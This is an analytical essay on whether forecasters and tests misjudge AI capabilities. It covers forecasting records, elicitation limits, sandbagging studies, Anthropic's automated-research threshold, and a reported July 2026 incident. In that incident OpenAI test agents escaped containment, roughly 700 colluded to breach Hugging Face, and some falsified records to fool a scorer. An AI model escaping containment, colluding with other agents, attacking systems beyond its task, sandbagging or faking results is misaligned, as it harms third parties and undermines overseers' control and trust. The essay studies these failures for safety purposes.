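The 30% forecast on the weapons question isn't refuted because the event happened, since events given a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. Participants gave 60% and 65% to increases in OpenAI's risk levels for cybersecurity and model autonomy, and both happened. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion.) If the three probabilities were right and the events independent, all three increases would happen about 12% of the time. OpenAI also sets the risk levels itself, and it can choose a higher level because it can't rule a capability out, as it did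 with Astra.

Forecasters more clearly underestimated AI progress in biology. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most thought it would take until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

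This error could easily have been safety-critical. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. Anyone who planned around the experts' expected date would have prepared for a fifth of the risk they associated with that capability. The experts also thought that most of the added risk could be removed by safeguards against misuse of the models, along with customer screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. These measures take time to put in place, and o3's arrival left about five years less to do so than the experts had expected.

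But forecasters overestimated how much AI would help with practical work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work related to making a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the three main tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%.

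Forecasts about hacking scores, weapons risk levels and the virology test were too low, if we count the 30% forecast as an error, and the laboratory forecast was too high. A fair coin lands heads at least three times in four tosses 31% of the time, so these cases are consistent with no general tendency to underestimate AI. They are equally consistent with people underestimating AI on tests that a model takes at a computer and overestimating how much it would help a novice in a laboratory. Hacking takes place almost entirely on computers, so if that pattern is real, underestimation is a more immediate concern for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

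### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts from several groups, along with Todd's own. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

Many of the forecasts came from FRI's monthly panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. He was more optimistic than most of its members and predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

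The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found less pessimism among its experts, but their median forecast still gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. In Grace's surveys, researchers had expected AI to produce proofs good enough for a top mathematics journal in 2066, and later in 2037. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

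Todd's revenue comparison needs more care. He reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and that the companies had reached $100 billion by July. He takes the total from Epoch AI's data and doesn't explain how it counts sales through partners. Axios reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion lower than the $70 billion widely reported in September, because the higher figure counted partner sales in full. The July total may be too high for the same reason.

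The superforecasters' figure still looks too low. OpenAI's corrected $50 billion and the $65 billion that Todd gives for Anthropic in September add up to $115 billion. Anthropic also counts partner sales in full, but the total would fall below $90 billion only if leaving them out cut its revenue by more than $25 billion.

Company leaders may have been more than "slightly too optimistic". Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would take six months took between six and 18, up to three times as long. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only one had come true. Three of the four failed predictions came from the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

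*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses human abilities within a few years, also predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on its numerical forecasts was about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. At 75%, a development that the scenario placed 12 months away would take 16 months. But the scenario underestimated revenue. Its leading company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, compared with Anthropic's $65 billion.

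Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now. Todd was among them, although he expected AI capabilities to improve more slowly than they did.

### How the choice of forecasts affects the verdict

A selective list of bad predictions can make forecasters look either too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI progress. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) goes back to the 1950s and includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Because the archive contains only failed and unsettled predictions, it can't show how often optimists were right. Lists of sceptical predictions that ChatGPT proved wrong likewise can't show how often sceptics were right.

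Even a complete set of forecasts can lean one way because of the type of question. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes roughly ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. It counts 33 of the 69 graded so far as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Most predicted that something unusual would happen within 12 months, such as a company spending more than $1 billion to train a single model. Such a prediction can come true or prove premature, but it can hardly ever prove too slow. The report says that its errors were more often about timing than direction, as we should expect from this format.

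Grace's 2022 survey had the opposite problem when Alexander graded it in 2023, because a milestone forecast for 2027 could only have arrived early or not yet be due. The same applies to the virology test result that experts expected after 2030. In both cases the size of the error is informative, but its direction is much less so. The fairest comparisons use forecasts for a fixed date, scored on that date, which could have been too high or too low. The AI Digest survey and Steinhardt's contest both meet that standard, with quite different results.

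Benchmarks also limit how large a forecasting error can be. A forecast of 13% on MATH could be too high by at most 13 percentage points but too low by as many as 87. Between 5% and 10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified are probably faulty, which leaves a practical maximum of 90% to 95%, so a forecast of 88% could be too low by only about 2 to 7 points, however capable the models had become. The scale therefore exaggerates underestimation on new benchmarks and hides it on older ones where scores are near the maximum.

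### Many misses from a few surprises

Todd attributes most of his errors to one mistaken judgment. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and many of his forecasts underestimated progress. One model, o3, also raised the best scores on two benchmarks, from 2% to about 25% on FrontierMath and from 55% to about 72% on SWE-bench Verified.

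If $n$ errors have the same spread and a shared cause gives every pair a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as informative as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, 20 missed forecasts are worth about two. Adding more questions barely helps, since at that correlation even a thousand of them would be worth no more than two.

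The dozens of misses since 2021 may therefore reflect only two or three large surprises, such as the rapid gains from bigger language models and then from models that reason at length before answering. That is little evidence of a lasting bias. For safeguards, though, shared causes are a reason for more caution, because a single advance can lead a developer to underestimate a model's hacking, biology and autonomy capabilities at the same time.

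### Do forecasters learn?

After his poor forecasts in 2021, Steinhardt made new ones in mid-2022. A year later, the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. Todd says he corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. The median AI Digest forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual score before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% above it afterwards. The Epoch AI writer who scored the survey had expected a result well over 50% and blames this partly on reading too much into o3. On Metaculus, the expected date for an early form of general AI moved from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 came out in 2020. According to Alexander, forecasters then added about 15 years to the date for no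 obvious reason before lowering it again.

More recent evidence suggests that some groups still underestimate AI progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), FRI asked its panel in April and May how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. Even after several years of faster progress than they expected, these forecasters allowed almost eight months for a gain that had mostly arrived within three weeks.

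### Where the premise holds

Forecasts of AI's performance in mathematics, programming and written tests are probably too low when they come from superforecasters, the general public or broad surveys of AI researchers, most clearly when they look a year or more ahead. Forecasts by AI specialists need a smaller upward correction, and the AI Digest results give little reason to adjust their one-year benchmark forecasts at all. Revenue is an exception, because even people who expected very fast progress underestimated it. Raising forecasts about robotics or practical laboratory help, or the forecasts company leaders make in public, would usually make them less accurate.

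None of these studies measured how well developers predict the abilities of their own next models, which matters most for their safeguards. The nearest substitute is company leaders' public forecasts, which tend to predict faster progress than occurs, but leaders have investors and customers to impress. Measuring how much access to unreleased models helps forecasters would require companies to record their internal forecasts before training a model and publish them with the results.

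## How far do tests misjudge what a finished model can do?

A developer can correct a bad forecast of a model's capabilities by testing the finished model, but tests can also underestimate or overestimate what the model can do. A model may fail a task that it could have done with better tools, or score well on a benchmark and then be of little help in a real laboratory.

### Weak elicitation and small budgets

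In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking skill. A buffer overflow is a programming error that lets an attacker write data where it doesn't belong. When Google researchers on Project Naptime gave the same model tools such as a debugger, it exploited 71% of the overflows on its first attempt and all of them when it had several. As Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a test can prove that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought out everything a model can do.

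How much this matters depends on who would do the harm. To rule out misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at bringing out a model's abilities. They can be if they are free to retrain the model and nobody steals it and retrains it too. Harm from a misaligned model acting on its own is harder to rule out, because the model might use skills that no human tester thought to look for. Barnett and Thiergart also thought that a model's abilities might become easier to bring out as companies trained models to use tools directly, though they were very unsure.

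Testers can also stop too soon. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Folkerts, Payne and colleagues report that raising the limit on tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The improvement cost money but required no expertise, so a test with the smaller limit would understate what a well-funded attacker could do, though it might be about right for an amateur.

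Small shortfalls also multiply. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) consider a test with nine settings, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning mode. If each setting lets a model show 95% of what it can do, together they let it show $0.95^9$, or 63%. At 90% each, the result is 39%. This assumes the losses are independent, but good tools can partly make up for a poor prompt. Their worked example, based on a programming benchmark, ends at 12% of a leading model's performance. But four of its steps also switch to an older or weaker model, so poor elicitation accounts for only part of the drop.

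### Tasks that have become too easy

A test also underestimates a model that passes nearly everything in it. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it could estimate only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours).

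Eight-hour tasks barely distinguish between models at that level. Under the time-horizon formula with $\beta = 1$, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete an eight-hour task 67% of the time, and one with a 55-hour horizon should complete it 87% of the time. On ten such tasks, the stronger model would pass about two more, a difference that could easily arise by luck. Yet at the growth rate that METR measured up to January 2026, moving from one end of the interval to the other would take more than nine months.

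The research abilities that Kinniment and colleagues found harder to measure in their update of 20 November 2026 were difficult to measure partly because they were improving rapidly. As models get better, testers need longer tasks, and to find out how long each task takes, they have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on it. METR already skips some releases because it lacks the capacity to test them all.

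### Studies of outdated models

People outside AI companies often learn about AI from published research, much of which describes models that were already behind the best available when researchers tested them. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers, nearly all published between January 2022 and April 2026, that tested language models on practical work in fields such as medicine, law and programming. Where they could, they compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. GPT-5 scores 150 on it.

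The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 nine months apart, and they differ by 7.9 points. At that pace, the median paper was about a year behind.

The true gap may be much smaller, though. Most papers don't state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate the date. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about four months. Those may be the more careful papers, so neither figure clearly represents the whole literature.

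About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. Only about a fifth of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. A regulator who reads that AI can't diagnose a disease may therefore be reading about a cheap, old model with reasoning turned off. Gringras and Salahshoor caution that the conclusion could still be right, because a newer model might fail too. Developers that test their own latest models avoid this particular error.

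### Sandbagging

A model might also fail a test on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues studied whether testers would notice. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones but couldn't do so reliably. Some models imitated a weaker model so well that methods that looked only at their answers failed to detect them.

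Further training worked better, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. The training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer choosing safeguards mainly needs to know what the model can do, which the training revealed even when the testers couldn't tell which models had been sandbagging.

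The researchers in that study had taught the models to sandbag, and a model that learned to do so on its own might be harder to retrain. Barnett and Thiergart add that such retraining requires examples of correct answers, which testers can't provide for a type of attack that no human has discovered.

There is less evidence of sandbagging in real safety tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR had another AI review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped its researchers conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also found many cases of cheating, which inflates a score if nobody notices it.

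A clean result from one model may not hold for later models, which may be better at recognising tests. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), calls for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested and may be hiding what it can do.

### Automated AI research at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic had to judge how far AI was automating its own research, as its best tests were running out. Under the July version of its policy, the threshold for automated AI research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. "Dramatic acceleration" also meets the threshold. This means that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate, and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and will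 plausibly speed progress up further. The baseline is the fastest rate of progress that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81. Doubling the rate is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the productivity doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. At the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to check the logs for security threats and concerning behaviour, among other measures.

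In a February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Models had saturated most tests of autonomy by then, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's case drew on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. The report also failed to account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

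METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of what people had learned since Opus 4.6's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in any key field, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company still hadn't reached the threshold. AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its clearest tests had stopped registering improvements. Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. It still considered the most serious risks low. But it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity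 incidents, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic had also rewritten two of its thresholds since the previous report, including the one for AI research. The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons had covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, while the new version covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said its models might provide significant help but didn't meet the new threshold. A model can therefore end up below a threshold even if the developer hasn't changed its estimate of what the model can do.

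Outside testers had limited means of checking. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 that September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It also had ten working days to run a few of its own tests.

On 5 November, METR published the results of a much deeper investigation in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's researchers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But they thought that the August report had understated the acceleration, and that those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

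METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers had spent eleven weeks at the company, studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main public figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

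A bell curve fitted to that interval gives roughly even odds that the true rate had at least doubled. These odds leave out uncertainty about method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration.

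The estimate also depended on which models METR could include. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier Anthropic document put the figure at about 1.7, and that adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could have missed much of the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

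Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redacted material might not settle the question, because METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version of the report that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the investigation and didn't see the unredacted report.

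**Anthropic's announcement.** On 10 November, Anthropic told US regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

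Anthropic may have underestimated the acceleration in August, as METR thinks, or its research may have sped up further between August and November. The threshold also counts progress that the company only expects, so the company can meet it without a test result from any existing model. METR accepted the company's overall view of catastrophic risk in both reviews, so there is no sign that any underestimation was safety-critical.

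Anthropic's methods are more worrying than its conclusions. METR accepted the conclusion Anthropic reached in February but considered the evidence for it inadequate. By August, Anthropic's clearest tests could no longer measure improvements. An outside group needed eleven weeks and exceptional access to produce an estimate, and its range still extended from well below the threshold to well above it. If research continues to accelerate, the results of a similar investigation will become outdated sooner.

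### When tests make a model look too capable

Overestimation often comes from the difference between a test and the work it is meant to represent. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had matched top virologists on questions about laboratory work. That summer, Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial that forecasters had been too optimistic about. Some of the 153 novices had help from AI models, and others had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

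So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was significant either. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give novices a virologist's skills, but much weaker evidence that they provided no help. It doesn't cover trained biologists or the models of late 2026.

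Models have also fallen short when researchers asked them to produce new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they already knew about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

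In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

These experiments were small and, as with other tests, better elicitation might raise the low scores. The scores are compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can speed up research by doing the engineering while people supply the ideas. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and companies can easily train models to do better. It warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

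Counting output can exaggerate progress in a similar way. If a researcher spends half the time on something other than code, making the coding eight times faster speeds up the whole job by only

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/8} \approx 1.8.$$

If coding takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could at most double the researcher's speed. Thomas Kwa of METR uses a model of this kind of bottleneck to argue that a large rise in Anthropic's code output does not necessarily mean an equally large rise in research, though some of his colleagues disagree.

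Cotra started from METR's estimate of overall progress and calculated a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, that progress has to be two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter about equally, the labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raised her estimate to about ten times because the easiest improvements run out first.

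Cotra's estimate is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally. But METR had criticised the February survey partly because METR's own earlier research found that people judge such speed-ups badly. Cotra's estimate also depends on METR's doubling, and would fall sharply if the true acceleration were 1.4.

A high average score can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, contains 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every slightly different version of a question. Most of the wrong answers came from problems with visual perception. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and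 hide its worst. Because they built the exam from known weaknesses, it probably makes models look less reliable than they are on typical easy questions.

Some risks depend mostly on a model's best performance, and others on its worst. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. A company that uses a model to watch for dangerous behaviour by other models needs it to work consistently, and a model that succeeds 40% of the time has only a 1% chance of succeeding five times in a row, if its attempts are independent. A company can therefore end up with inadequate safeguards by overestimating its monitoring model's reliability, as well as by underestimating an attacker.

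### Which way does a test err?

The direction of the error depends on what someone wants to learn from the result.

| Evidence | Question | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| A short test with few tools | What could a skilled attacker get from this model? | Too low |
| A benchmark that the model nearly completes | How much stronger is it than the last model? | Too low |
| A published study of an older model | What can the best AI do now? | Too low |
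| A high score on tasks with checkable answers | Could the model do the whole job? | Too high |
| A count of code produced | How much faster is research? | Too high |
| A trial with novices | How much would the same model help an expert? | Unclear |

A single result can therefore be too low for one purpose and too high for another. For example, a hacking benchmark may understate what an attacker could do with better tools and overstate how often the model would succeed against a company that is watching its network. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people using time horizons for software tasks to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce. That conclusion overstates what AI can do, even if the measured time horizons are too low. Applying the same upward correction to every test would make some of these errors worse.

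Testers can't prove that a capability is absent, but a failed test doesn't suggest that a model is hiding one either. Suppose that before testing, a developer sees a 20% chance that its model can carry out a particular attack. If the model has the ability, the test will bring it out 90% of the time. If it doesn't, it always fails. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2.4\%.$$

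With a weaker test that brings out the ability only half the time, the chance falls to 11%. If the test is worthless, or if any capable model would certainly sandbag, the chance stays at 20%. Doubts about the test can therefore raise the developer's estimate back to the original 20%, but no higher.

To justify a higher estimate, the developer needs a result that is more likely from a model with the ability than from one without it. For example, the model might fail easy questions while passing hard ones, or write in its reasoning that it should get an answer wrong. Without such evidence, the developer has no more reason than before to think the model is capable of the attack, though a 2.4% chance may still be worth guarding against if the attack would be catastrophic.

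## Did underestimation cause the OpenAI containment failure of July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. If OpenAI contained the models poorly because it underestimated their capabilities, that underestimation was safety-critical. But OpenAI may instead have misjudged what the models were inclined to do, or it may have had enough evidence and failed to act on it.

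### The incident

The test, ExploitGym, gives a model a known flaw in a piece of software and asks it to build a working attack. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block such work, to measure the most its models could do. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI names two models, its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a research model of similar size that it never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

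Agents running on these models reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Once they could run code in one part of its systems, they gained administrator access to several server clusters in less than 13 hours.

About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, so some of their figures are estimates.

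Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. It went to the police before it knew who was responsible (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026), and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to agents attacking its internal systems, and a day later it connected them to the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI.

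The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had found no sign of changes to its public models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

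None of this improved the agents' scores. OpenAI first said the agents had been looking for the test's solutions, but METR found that they already had a way to produce the right answers. The agents' written reasoning showed that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this kind of cheating.

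### Did OpenAI underestimate what the models could do?

In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that other agents also used. This arrangement could contain them only if they could not break into the service and the agents sharing it kept to their own tasks.

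OpenAI writes in its technical report that its controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time", and that some needed strengthening given the capabilities the models had shown. This is the clearest evidence that OpenAI designed the environment for weaker models. Relying on software to contain the models was also a poor choice for this test, which measured how well they could break software.

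OpenAI had foreseen some of the danger. On 1 July one of its engineers, Abhishek Bhardwaj, told a conference that models might try to take control of their machines in an "overzealous" attempt to help. The Stack reports that his talk was about making the agents' sandboxes, the closed environments they run in, harder to break. In July the agents got out through the service OpenAI had connected to those sandboxes.

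OpenAI published its safety assessment of Sol, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the day after the agents reached the internet and two days before they broke into Hugging Face. The system card rated the model High for hacking but not Critical, and reported that in tests Sol was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". Seven weeks later, OpenAI's technical report described the incident as a successful attack on "hardened production environments".

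The two statements are easier to reconcile than they seem. The system card covers Sol and two smaller models, but the research model was responsible for most of the attack. One Sol agent did run code on a Hugging Face server, but it was repeating an attack that another agent had already worked out. "Hardened" can also describe very different levels of security. The tests behind Sol's rating included the browsers Chromium and Firefox, which are among the most heavily defended programs in the world, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face started with login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI evidently didn't think the incident had disproved its rating, because it gave an updated version of Sol the same High rating in August.

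OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so it could have rated a single agent correctly and still badly underestimated what they could do together. If 10,000 agents each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, at least one would almost certainly succeed. OpenAI's agents also shared what they found, so one success could help hundreds of others. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time, although it is hard to be sure without further experiments.

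### Did OpenAI underestimate what the models would do?

OpenAI had also tested how often Sol overstepped its instructions. It found that on coding tasks, Sol went beyond what the user wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, but still rarely.

A low average rate can hide a very high rate in particular circumstances. The 700 agents that joined the attack were at most a few per cent of those that OpenAI launched. But of 533 agents already in contact with the group before the attack, over 90% quickly joined. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they expected the group's work to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. Some refused. One agent paused over whether it should attack a real company, then went ahead after another agent told it to.

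Impossible tasks made this behaviour more likely. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks, but 93% of those that the agents discussed with one another. Agents were also more likely to join the group when OpenAI let them reason longer.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked the systems around them during this test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models had ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A company that measured this rate only in its finished product could therefore get an accurate result for its customers but underestimate the rate in its own laboratory by a factor of 100.

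OpenAI's training had probably made matters worse. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they had no reason to touch, and some earned rewards for tasks they completed this way.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, later listed five things she had been very wrong about before the investigation. She had imagined a few agents escaping separately, but more than a thousand worked together, and they communicated more extensively than she had expected. She had also wrongly thought they wanted the test's answers. It surprised her that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and that agents worked so hard to falsify their records to fool the scorer. METR found successful falsification, all of it small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts, and couldn't rule out that it had missed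 more.

All five surprises concern what the agents did together or what they were trying to achieve, not how well a single agent could hack. That fits an underestimate of propensity better than one of capability, but Cotra was comparing the evidence with early public accounts of the incident. OpenAI had much more information, so we can't infer from her surprise what the company had expected.

OpenAI did have reason to expect some misbehaviour. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by the security company Irregular, described AI agents that were doing routine work in a simulated corporate network and began attacking it without instructions. METR had documented dozens of incidents in which agents at the major AI companies acted against their developers' intentions, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused internal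 use of another long-running model after it behaved in ways that the company's tests hadn't caught. But nobody seems to have reported cooperation on this scale before July.

### What did OpenAI already know?

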